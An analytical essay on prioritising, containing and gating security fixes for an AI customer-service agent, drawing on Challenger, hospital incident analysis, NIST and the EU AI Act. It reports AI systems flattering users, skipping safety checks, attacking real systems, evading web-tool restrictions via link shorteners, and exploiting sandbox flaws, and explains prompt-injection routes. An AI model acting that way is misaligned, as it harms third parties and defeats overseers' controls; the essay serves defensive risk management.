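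Thiokol had calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and had shown in the laboratory that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. That narrow margin became the argument for continuing to fly. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The second ring had held but was also damaged.

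Marshall responded with a launch constraint, which by definition should have stayed in force until someone resolved the problem or showed that it would not occur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed the constraint and then waived it for every flight. The Presidential Commission reported six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last launch and found that the senior officials who approved that launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy described the constraint as a duty to review the latest evidence before each flight, so in practice it was an advisory gate, despite its name.

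The nozzle rings eroded again on four of the six flights. Each safe return may have made the next waiver easier to grant, but six safe returns are weak evidence that the flights were safe. If every flight had a 10% chance of disaster, all six would return safely 53% of the time.

The constraint arose from damage to a nozzle joint, but the Presidential Commission found that Challenger was lost through a different joint, between the two lower segments of the right booster. Marshall's record of erosion in that type of joint showed no similar constraint. The case therefore does not show that managers waived a warning about the part that failed, but the gate still gave little protection. If managers had held every flight until they understood the nozzle damage, Challenger would not have flown that day, and they would have had time to ask whether their analysis of the other joints was also wrong.

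The waivers were easy to grant and hard to notice because the same manager imposed and lifted the constraint, and nobody above him saw the running total. Each waiver also covered only one flight, so none looked like a decision to live with the problem. Someone also wrongly recorded the problem as closed. A company that allows waivers for weekly releases of its AI agent could repeat all of these mistakes.

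### OpenAI's sycophancy update

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that safety tests could block a launch, but mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

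Before the launch, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI relied on these positive results over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

The testers' concern was only advisory, and evidence that was easier to count outweighed it. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial then measured, in effect, whether users liked the result, so part of the evidence came from the same source as the problem.

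Giving the testers power to block the release might have prevented it, but they had not specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. If OpenAI had required a named and measured failure before blocking, the gate would not have stopped the release, because nobody had measured sycophancy.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. In a post a week after the rollout, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the user trials look good. OpenAI didn't specify who may waive such a block or what evidence a waiver needs, which seem the most important details in light of Challenger.

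### Hard blocks in the ProofAgent Index

A release gate based on an overall score can let a serious failure through if good results elsewhere offset it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a score with rules to prevent this. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which develops the tool that calculates the score.

The ProofAgent Index combines four scores from 0 to 100. They cover the agent's behaviour in tests (E), the quality of its instructions and other context (Q), evidence that it complies with the relevant rules (C), and the company's arrangements for controlling it (G). With equal weights, the index is

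index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

An agent needs an index of 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready". A hard block caps the index at 64, whatever the other scores. Reasons for a hard block include a critical safety failure, misuse of a tool, missing compliance evidence and a model too weak for the level of risk. The assessment tool also reports the uncapped index, so a blocked team can see whether its repairs are helping.

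Multiplying the scores penalises a low one more than averaging does, but often only slightly. One of the health-care agents in the paper scored 52 for behaviour and 92, 92 and 93 on the other three measures. Its index was 80, compared with an ordinary average of 82. Its behaviour score could have dropped to 23, with the others unchanged, before the index fell below 65. The hard block is therefore the main safeguard against an agent that behaves badly but has excellent paperwork.

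Bousetouane tested twelve setups, which combined three models, two industries, and weak or strong context. He then ran each setup through ten new tests designed to make it fail.

| | Passed the new tests | Failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | 0 | 6 |
| No hard block | 4 | 2 |

All six blocked agents failed, which is encouraging, but the index would have rejected them anyway because their scores ranged from 20 to 57 before any cap. The block did not change any scores. The paper's reported improvement in the ranking of agents from the block, from 0.97 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, must therefore be an error, since identical scores produce the same ranking.

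The two unblocked failures matter more. One was the health-care agent with the behaviour score of 52, which the index rated "ready with caveats". Both involved the weakest model, which made a mistake in 52% of turns in a larger set of tests, even with strong context. The rules allow a block when a model is too weak for the risk, which seems to be true here, but no block applied. A hard-block rule protects only against failures that someone has defined in advance with a strict enough threshold.

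### When an AI model checks the evidence

An AI model that approves a release may not look at the safety evidence unless the process requires it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* let four models choose whether to read a safety report before launching a system. Claude Opus 4.8 read it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. Newer models may behave differently.

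In a separate test with 50 scenarios, looking at the evidence cost either nothing or 60 points, while a successful launch earned 100.

| Model | Looked when free | Looked when it cost 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% |

Skipping the evidence was sometimes the better choice under the test's scoring. A failure after launch lost 150 points, and cancelling scored 0. Suppose every problem led to failure unless the model found it and cancelled. With a 10% chance of a problem, launching without looking at the evidence would earn 75 points on average, while looking at the evidence, which deducted 60 points, would earn 30. With a 70% chance, looking would be better, with an average loss of 30 points instead of 75. The models did not follow this arithmetic closely. In the main test, raising the stated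 chance from 10% to 70% increased how often each model looked by at most 21 percentage points.

Wording that made the check part of a formal process had mixed effects. When models lost 60 points for looking, adding a duty to fix any problem found, with possible delay or cancellation, raised the rate at which GPT-5.5 looked from 33% to 55% and Opus 4.8's from 72% to 96%. It made little difference to the other two models. A company that wants its AI reviewer to read the evidence would do better to give it the report automatically than to rely on wording.

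Once the models had read about a problem serious enough to require a halt, they usually responded correctly, from 88% of the time for o3 to 100% for the two Claude models. They did worse with milder problems, where the expected answer was to launch with partial mitigation. For three of the four models, most explanations for choosing this option acknowledged the problem without specifying any measure that someone could later check. Another AI model labeled the explanations, and its labels are approximate. The pattern matters for waivers because a gate that accepts "we will mitigate this" without a specific measure or date leaves the finding open, with no way to tell whether anyone is working on it.

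## What counts as a fix, and what can be done while a hard one waits?

Effort-first thinking can also affect which remedy a team chooses. Suppose the company's engineers add a line to the agent's instructions telling it to ignore commands in customer e-mails, and this lowers the harm rate of the prompt injection (B) from 60 points a day to 45. The line takes half a day to write and test, so it removes 30 points per day of effort, twice the score of the library update (E). Under the ratio rule, the team should add it first. Marking B as closed afterwards would be a mistake, because the remaining 45 points a day would drop off the list even though they exceed the harm from any other finding on it.

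### Weak remedies in hospitals

After a serious incident, hospitals often carry out a root cause analysis to find the underlying causes and recommend changes. Researchers grade these recommendations by how much they rely on people behaving differently. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* uses a scale adapted from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, on which training is weak, a standard communication tool is medium and an engineering control is strong. One of its examples of a strong recommendation is to change the electronic record so that only a doctor of a certain rank can authorise new criteria for calling the emergency team.

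In a review of local health-care investigations, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* found that fewer than 7% of the recommendations were strong or aimed at the wider system. *Our first review*, which covers public hospitals in Hong Kong, found that investigators who traced an incident to staff behaviour usually recommended discussing it at department meetings, re-educating the staff involved or holding a one-off training session. One investigation concerned a wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, caused partly by unclear spoken communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators didn't explain what had been unclear, and recommended describing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

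People also favour weak remedies when trying to prevent errors that haven't happened yet. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, pharmacists proposed 35 remedies, of which 16 were weak, 14 intermediate and only 5 strong. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 62% of studies recommended new or changed procedures, 54% recommended checks and 44% recommended training. Many of these remedies would add to the staff's workload. An overloaded team should be wary of them, because a remedy that is quick to introduce can take up staff time every day afterwards.

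Effort probably explains part of this pattern. Stronger remedies often require overhauling the whole institution, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*. But the pharmacists may also have had little training in how to design errors out of a system, so they may not have thought of stronger remedies.

The grades are also judgements about what is likely to work, and some evidence conflicts with them. *The ‘Double Helix’ model of quality monitoring* tracked whether problems in a medical laboratory came back after staff dealt with them. After external assessments, about 95% of problems treated with training did not recur, compared with 5 of the 7 treated by changing the laboratory's information system. Seven cases are too few for a firm comparison, and staff may have used training for the simpler problems. Still, a weak remedy sometimes works, and a team can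 measure whether it has by tracking whether the problem recurs.

### Ranking remedies for an agent

For an AI agent, a strong remedy should depend as little as possible on the model or people behaving well. That suggests the following order, from weakest to strongest.

| Remedy | Example | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tell the agent to ignore commands in e-mails | The model obeys every time |
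| Filter | Screen incoming e-mails for injected commands | The filter recognises new wordings |
| Human approval | A person checks each message before it goes out | The person reads carefully |
| Limit on amounts | The payment code refuses refunds above a cap | The cap covers every way to pay |
| Removal of a tool or data source | The agent can't send messages | Nobody restores the tool |
| Redesign | The agent can open only the sender's own records | The design has no gaps |

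The order is a rule of thumb, since a careful approver can do more good than a badly set cap.

An instruction may fail even if the model understands the situation. In September 2026, Anthropic examined incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Researchers edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, recognised that real harm was now more likely but attacked anyway. This was a single transcript, and the edit explained the setting without forbidding the attack. Still, the result is a reason not to close a serious finding just because the instructions are now clearer.

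Filters can help a great deal without solving the problem. Suppose a filter stops nine out of ten injected e-mails, cutting the success rate from 5% to 0.5%. An attacker who sends fifty independent e-mails would then have a 22% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 92%.

Human approval is quick to set up but takes work for as long as it lasts. If the agent sends 1,000 messages a day and each takes thirty seconds to check, approval takes more than eight hours a day. A team that counts only the set-up time will underestimate the effort. Tired approvers may also start to approve messages without reading them.

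Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide when an agent needs one of the stronger remedies. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse it, Meta advises that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes input from untrustworthy sources
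- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

In Meta's example, a spam e-mail could contain instructions for an inbox assistant to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack requires all three properties, so the developer can prevent it by letting the assistant read only e-mails from trusted senders, by keeping it away from private data, or by having a person approve what it sends. An agent can also switch between combinations of properties partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

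The agent in the running example has all three properties, since it reads customers' e-mails, looks up their orders, and sends messages and refunds. Stopping it from sending messages would not satisfy the rule, because it could still issue refunds. The company would also need a person to approve refunds, or some other reliable check on them.

Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent that follows it could still misread an order and refund too much.

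A redesign has to address what the agent may do for each person. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there. If the redesign for B enforces each customer's own permissions, the agent could have nothing to leak even if it obeys an injected command.

### Retesting before closing a finding

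A few clean reruns are poor evidence that a fix works. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge, the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate (about 21%), ten reruns would all be clean about 10% of the time even if nobody had changed anything. Nine failures also give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate were 11%, which these results don't rule out, all ten would be clean about 31% of the time.

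A team should therefore measure the failure rate before it changes anything, and decide in advance how many reruns it needs. It also has to track what else has changed. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and no longer does so as standard. Clean runs without internet access would show that the restriction works, but not whether the model would behave better with access restored. To test a structural fix, the team has to remove the restriction in a safe test environment and rerun the test.

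Repeating the original prompt injection e-mail shows only whether the agent now resists that e-mail. Someone who did not write the fix should write new injection e-mails, since whoever wrote the fix is likely to test the wordings it was built for. The team should also test ordinary customer requests, because an agent that refuses everything would pass every injection test.

Hard limits need a different kind of test. If the payment code rejects a refund above the cap once, it will reject the same request every time, so few repeats are needed. The team also has to look for ways around the cap. A cap of $50 per refund does little good if the agent can issue fifty refunds to the same customer, which the missing rate limit (F) would allow.

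Two cases show how such limits can fail. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a rule that let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. The rule was meant to stop an attacker from making the model build a web address that contained private data. Ayush Paul found that the tool could also follow links embedded in web pages, which created a loophole. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports a case with no attacker, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool.

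Logs can reveal routes that a planned test misses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over records of the company's recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside the company's sandbox tools, which isolate a model from other systems, the monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach something it shouldn't. They did find incorrect sandbox settings that models had made use of, though none of this compromised an outside system.

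If a retest shows that the harm rate has fallen but is still well above zero, the team should record the new rate and leave the finding open.

### Containment in the running example

The team can prevent much of the harm from A and B in a day and a half. A refund cap takes half a day and cuts the harm rate of the uncapped refunds (A) from 40 to 4. Turning off the agent's outbound messages takes one day and cuts B's from 60 to 10. Neither measure removes the cause. The agent still decides on refunds it shouldn't and still obeys injected commands, so we can assume that the structural fixes take as long as before.

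A and B then become two jobs each, and the ratio rule ranks all eight jobs by the harm that each one removes.

| Job | Harm removed (points per day) | Effort (days) | Score | Day finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap refunds (A) | 36 | 0.5 | 72 | 0.5 |
| Turn off outbound messages (B) | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Replace the library (E) | 15 | 1 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Add a rate limit (F) | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
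| Clarify the wording (D) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Add the log field (C) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Structural fix for A | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Structural fix for B | 10 | 30 | 0.33 | 43.5 |

Total harm falls from about 3,019 points to about 684, although the whole list now takes a day and a half longer.

With these eight jobs, the order matters much less than before. Effort-first leads to between 753 and 823 points, depending on how the team breaks ties, and always doing the job that removes the most harm leads to about 797. Either rule with containment does far better than the ratio rule without it. A team caught in a long argument about the order of its list might do better to look for what it could switch off.

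The 684-point total leaves out the agent's lost usefulness. Without outbound messages, staff must send the agent's replies themselves. Suppose this is as bad for the company as 20 points of harm a day. Turning the messages off still gives a net benefit of 30 points a day for one day of work, so it stays near the top. But the structural fix for B now removes 10 points of harm and restores 20 points of usefulness a day, which raises its score to 1 and puts it ahead of the structural fix for A. In that order, the total is about 1,404 points, still less than half the total without containment. If the lost usefulness exceeded 50 points a day, turning the messages off would do more harm than good.

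### Containment in practice

Anthropic used containment on a large scale in October 2026, after it found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Claude had used link shorteners, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

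*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. Anthropic also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. This makes the choice easier to understand, because the company could cut off access at once, but nobody knew how long better training would take. Without that access, its evaluations presumably reveal less about how Claude behaves on the live internet, where some of these problems appeared.

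Containment can block specific actions instead of removing a tool from every task. Anthropic had earlier built a classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic says that when the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This interferes less with ordinary work than a complete ban, but it works only if the classifier recognises the attempt.

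In ordinary software, a common way to contain a flaw is to take the machine off the public internet. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* estimates that this can move 76.7% of the machine's CVEs to longer deadlines under CISA's directive. Tenable sells exposure management software, so it benefits from a high estimate, but this one looks oddly low. In CISA's table, every flaw outside KEV gets a longer deadline once the system is no longer exposed, and nearly all CVEs are outside KEV. Tenable may have counted only the flaws that can then wait until the next scheduled upgrade.

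Either way, the figure measures how many deadlines move. All the flaws remain, and an attacker who gets into the network by another route can still use them.

### When a temporary measure becomes permanent

Containment lowers the score of the structural fix that should follow it. In the running example, A's score drops from 5 to 0.5 and B's from 2 to 0.33. If the team also faces the earlier overload of ten half-day findings a week, each of those scores 1 and goes ahead of the remaining work on A and B. The team then contains A and B in the first two days but never fixes either.

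The ratio rule is right on these numbers. A and B, while contained, still cause 14 points of harm a day. Their structural fixes would take 38 days, enough time for the team to close 76 small findings that together cause 38 points of harm a day.

The 14 points assume the containment will last, but months later an engineer who has never heard of B might turn outbound messages back on for a new feature. B's harm rate would then return to 60. If nobody noticed for thirty days, the company would suffer an extra 1,500 points of harm, more than twice the 684 points for the whole list. People who miss the tool will also keep asking for it back, and restoring it takes minutes, while the redesign takes thirty days.

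Counting lost usefulness helps ensure that the structural fix eventually gets done. Once the loss from the missing messages exceeds 20 points a day, the redesign scores above the new findings, and the team would start it even under overload. For the refund cap, the threshold is 4 points a day. Containment that sacrifices little usefulness is therefore the most likely to become permanent, and a team that still wants to remove the cause has to reserve time for it.

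A clear condition for ending the containment also helps. Under CISA's directive, an agency that defers fixing a flaw must document why. According to Tenable, it must also reassess the decision if one of the four criteria changes, for example if the machine goes back on the public internet. A similar record would have warned the engineer who restored the messages.

Anthropic went further when it paused some AI training and reassigned teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its previous work. That gave the people who wanted the restriction lifted a reason to finish the security work. The company in the example could similarly keep outbound messages off until the redesigned agent passes its injection tests with messages turned on.

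## How should a triage policy for an AI agent be written and checked?

The policy below combines the ratio rule with containment, reserved time and a few blocking gates. It is written for the company in the running example, so its thresholds are invented and another company would have to choose its own. Nobody has tested the whole policy against a simpler one. The last column shows which steps are supported by evidence or a proof and which rest on judgement.

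| Step | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify and merge | Reproduce each finding, then merge those with the same cause | Evidence |
| 2. Score | Two people who won't make the fix estimate its harm rate, and engineers estimate effort afterwards | Judgement |
| 3. Contain | Contain anything that does 20 or more points of harm a day within three working days | Arithmetic, but the threshold is judgement |
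| 4. Order | Rank the remaining work by the ratio rule | Proof, if the estimates are sound |
| 5. Reserve | Keep two days in five for structural fixes to serious findings | Queueing theory, but the two days are judgement |
| 6. Assign | Give each serious finding one named owner, a date for containment and a date for the structural fix | Some evidence for owners, judgement for dates |
| 7. Gate | Block on four conditions, and let every other finding stay advisory for 90 days | Indirect evidence |
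| 8. Waive | Let a waiver last 30 days, signed by someone outside the product team | Case histories and judgement |

A finding counts as serious if it scored 20 or more before containment. It stays serious until the team removes the cause, so turning off a tool doesn't change its status.

### Scoring before ranking

Merging duplicate findings comes first because duplicates distort every later step. In the test by Boston and colleagues, a single defect produced more than 10,000 findings. The team should keep every test case from the merged findings, since it will need them to retest the fix.

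Verification shouldn't delay containment. If an attack works 5% of the time, ten attempts to reproduce it will all fail about 60% of the time, so failing to reproduce it is weak evidence that the report is wrong. If a report describes harm above the threshold and nobody can confirm it within a day, the team should contain it anyway and investigate afterwards, since turning a tool back on takes minutes.

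The main reason to use separate scorers is that an engineer who knows the prompt injection (B) will take thirty days to fix may be tempted to underrate its severity. If that engineer rated it at 19 points a day instead of 60, it would no longer qualify for containment, and its ratio would fall from 2 to 0.6, putting it behind the missing log field (C). *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of NIST's voluntary guidance for managing AI risks, similarly recommends regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. This recommendation isn't evidence that separate scoring gives better estimates. If the two scorers differ by more than a factor of ten, a third person should review the finding, because an error that large can move it from one end of the list to the other.

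### How much time to reserve

Under overload, a large job can wait forever unless someone sets aside time for it, but deciding how much is harder. The table assumes that ten new half-day findings arrive each week, as before, and that the redesign for B comes before the structural fix for the uncapped refunds (A).

| Days reserved each week | B fixed | A fixed | Small findings closed each week | Growth in backlog each week |
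|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Week 30 | Week 38 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | Week 15 | Week 19 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | Week 10 | Week 13 | 4 | 6 |

In the example, reserving two days slightly increases harm. At the end of week 19, the team would have fixed A and B but would have about 87 small findings open, which together do 43.5 points of harm a day. If it had spent those days on small findings instead, only 11 would be open, doing 5.5 points of harm a day. A and B, still contained, would do another 14, and the company would lose 20 points of usefulness from the missing outbound messages, for a total of 39.5.

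So by week 19 the reservation adds about 4 points of harm a day, in exchange for protection if containment is less reliable than the plan assumes. For example, if someone lifts the refund cap, or customers find a way around it, on one day in nine, the expected extra harm from A is also 4 points a day. I expect containment to fail more often than that at many companies over several months, but there are no data to settle this.

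### Owners and deadlines

Each serious finding needs one named owner, even if the work crosses several teams. When Facebook's nightly reports went to developers who often had nothing to do with the faulty code, almost nobody fixed anything. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* suggests a good test, which is whether a bank could name the person accountable for each of its critical AI agents without making a phone call first. The owner of B doesn't have to write the redesign, but needs enough authority to get time from the people who run the payment code, the customer records and the agent's instructions.

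Companies often set deadlines they can't meet. According to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, while many aim for seven. In the same survey, 77% of practitioners said they struggle to meet deadlines, compared with 37% of executives. Among organisations that aim for three days, even those with a continuous testing programme succeed only 45% of the time, compared with 6% for those that test ad hoc, according to Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026). Cobalt's main report gives 10% for the ad hoc group, and only that figure fits its claim of a 4.5-fold difference.

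Setting separate dates for containment and repair avoids some of this. Three days is realistic for switching off outbound messages but far too short for redesigning how the agent reads customer records. The redesign date should be based on the engineering time available. Thirty days of work at two days a week takes fifteen weeks. An executive who wants it done in eight has to find more engineering time, or the team will miss the deadline.

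### The blocking conditions

The company blocks a release if any of these is true:

- an outsider can make the agent cause harm that the company can't undo
- the agent can move money, or change someone's records, beyond a limit enforced in code
- a serious finding has no owner or has passed its deadline
- a retest shows that a serious finding has come back.

The list is short because people work around gates that stop them too often. The gate applies only to releases that give the agent a new tool, permission, data source or model. Releases that only repair something are exempt, so the gate doesn't keep finished fixes from customers. If the agent is already live, the first two conditions also trigger containment, whatever the finding's score, because blocking the next version doesn't protect people using the current one.

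All other findings are advisory for 90 days and then become blocking. A missing log field is hardly serious enough to stop a release, but the deadline means someone has to fix it or sign a waiver accepting it. Without a deadline, the company can accept hundreds of small risks without anyone deciding to.

The advisory period has to fit the team's capacity. If the team in the example fixes its small findings oldest first, and uses the reserved days for small findings again after week 19, the longest wait is about ten weeks, so 90 days is enough. A 60-day period would be too short for some of the findings that arrive in week 9. If another large redesign took the reserved days after week 19, even a 90-day period would begin blocking releases in about week 28. Many advisory periods expiring close together can be a useful warning that the team is overloaded, but only if managers respond by adding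 capacity or reducing new features instead of granting many waivers.

Each waiver should name a specific measure that reduces the risk, and a date. The signer should see how many times the company has waived the same finding. Before Challenger, nobody above the booster manager saw that number. B still meets the first blocking condition after containment, so a product team that wants to add a tool during the fifteen-week redesign would need four 30-day waivers in a row. Under this policy, the third goes to the chief executive. It would be better for the product team to lend engineers to the redesign.

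### Higher and lower stakes

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework for its examiners in November 2026. OCC (2026) suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists reversibility and the scope of an agent's permissions among the relevant factors, and notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

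Following that logic, the gates might differ like this:

| | Assistant that drafts internal notes | Customer-service agent | Agent in health care or finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider can cause irreversible harm | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Serious harm possible without an attacker | Advisory | Blocks if code sets no limit | Blocks |
| Too few test runs to show a low failure rate | Advisory | Advisory | Blocks |
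| Advisory period | 180 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| Signer of waivers | Manager of another team | Head of security | Named executive, after clinical or compliance review |

The drafting assistant will rarely meet the first condition because it can't send anything. That changes once someone connects it to e-mail, so an agent that is getting a new tool should move to a stricter column before the release rather than at the next annual review.

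Stricter gates also require more staff. With the example's arrivals and staff, a 30-day advisory period would already be too short for some findings from week 3. In health care, a block can also do harm. Blocks in the Philadelphia trial delayed treatment for four patients. A hospital therefore needs a way for staff to do the agent's work by hand before it gives anyone the authority to switch the agent off.

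### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask

NIST comes close to the ratio rule. It recommends that organisations prioritise the treatment of AI risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". The first two make up the harm rate, and the third includes effort, but NIST gives no formula for combining them.

Another part of the guidance leans towards severity-first. Under NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the highest risks should get the most urgent attention, and an organisation should safely stop deployment if severe harm is already happening, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present. The library update (E) has a higher ratio than the prompt injection, so following the two parts of the guidance could lead to different orders. Containing B in the first two days largely removes the conflict. NIST also does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so the 20-point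 threshold would remain the company's own choice. NIST is now revising the framework.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its risk management rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An agent that answers questions about orders and pays refunds would probably fall outside both groups.

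The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, does not specify which risk providers must treat first. It requires them to reduce the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to a level "judged to be acceptable", but does not state who judges this. It does rank the remedies, requiring providers first to eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then to add controls for risks they can't eliminate. Providers must also give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

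This order matters for a contained finding because, under the ratio rule alone, an overloaded team might leave B contained forever. A provider of a high-risk system would find that hard to defend under Article 9 if a redesign were technically feasible, since the text refers to feasibility, not to how many days the work takes. The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. For an agent that fails in only some runs, that means choosing the acceptable failure rate and the number of test runs before seeing any results.

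### The six findings under the policy

Suppose the team has already verified the six findings and reserves Thursdays and Fridays for structural work. On Monday morning of the first week it caps refunds, and by midday on Tuesday it has turned off the agent's outbound messages. The ratio rule and the reserved days determine the rest of the schedule.

| Finding | Harm rate at the start | Treatment | Cause removed |
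|---|---|---|---|
| E. Vulnerable library | 15 | Ordinary queue | Week 1, Wednesday |
| F. No rate limit | 12 | Ordinary queue | Week 2, Tuesday |
| D. Unclear wording | 1.5 | Ordinary queue | Week 2, Tuesday |
| C. Missing log field | 0.5 | Ordinary queue | Week 2, Wednesday |
| B. Prompt injection | 60 | Contained at 10, then redesign | Week 15 |
| A. Uncapped refunds | 40 | Contained at 4, then redesign | Week 19 |

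B goes before A because B's redesign also restores the outbound messages. The 38 days of structural work take 19 weeks, more than twice as long as they would if the team worked on nothing else.

Over those 19 weeks, the six findings cause about 1,353 points of harm, and the missing messages reduce usefulness by another 1,470 points. The total, about 2,823, is still a little below the 3,019 points under the ratio rule without containment, even though the 3,019 figure assumes the team had no other work. The 2,823 total excludes harm from new findings.

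### Who should accept a nineteen-week wait?

The wait is easier to judge as a risk than as a number of weeks. Before containment, B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a leak each day. Containment reduces that to one in six thousand. The chance of a leak before the redesign is ready in week 15 is about 1.4%, counting only working days as the example does, or just under 2% if attackers also work at weekends. By these estimates, fixing B first without containment would take only thirty working days but carry a higher risk, 3.0%.

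They may still not be safe enough. If a second group of engineers could work on B full time from the start, the redesign would be ready after six weeks, and the risk would drop to about 0.6%. The company would avoid about 450 points of expected harm and 900 points of lost usefulness. Someone has to decide whether saving 1,350 points is worth thirty days of those engineers' time, and whether they could take on the redesign without slowing it down.

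An executive should make this decision, rather than the engineers who can supply these figures or the product manager whose new tools are held up by the gate. NIST assigns responsibility for decisions about AI risk to executive leadership. In the example, that means the executive who would have to explain a leak to customers and who can move people between teams. That executive should accept or reject the fifteen weeks in writing, along with the condition that outbound messages stay off.

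Customers bear much of the risk but take no part in the decision. NIST asks organisations to document the remaining risks to end users, partly so that users can learn about them. Publicly describing an unfixed prompt injection could help an attacker, so the company may have to limit what it publishes. It can at least tell customers that the agent has access to their order records and offer them a way to reach a person instead.

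### Signs that the policy is failing

By the middle of week 2, the team has closed four of the six findings. An effort-first team could close the same four in four days without containing anything. Both teams would report 67% of findings closed, but the open findings would still cause 14 points of harm a day for the first team and 100 for the second. To tell these teams apart, a company should track the total harm rate of open findings, even though the estimates behind it are rough.

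It should also compare closure rates for cheap and costly findings of the same severity. Suppose a company with several agents has these results for its high-risk findings:

| Estimated effort | Findings | Closed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| More than 10 days | 10 | 1 (10%) |

The overall rate, 74%, doesn't show the problem. Some gap is normal, because large jobs take longer and the ratio rule often puts them later. Managers should therefore check whether the nine open findings received the days reserved for them, and whether the team closed easy findings with lower ratios first. With only two serious findings, as in the example, percentages are useless, and someone should read the history of each finding.

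Average repair times can mislead because they leave out findings that are still open. If a team fixes four of ten serious findings in five days each and never touches the other six, its average repair time stays at five days for years. Half-life avoids this by counting unfixed findings too. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the number of days a company takes to fix half of all its findings. For high-risk findings, the half-life is 10 days for the best tenth of organisations and 249 for the slowest tenth.

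The choice of measure can change how an industry compares with others. In Cobalt's 2025 data, health care took a median of 58 days to resolve the serious findings it did fix, but had a half-life of 244 days, according to Security Magazine. Cobalt's *Financial Services Industry Strong at Prevention but Weak at Vulnerability Remediation* gives 61 and 147 days for financial services, so the two industries' medians differ by three days and their half-lives by 97.

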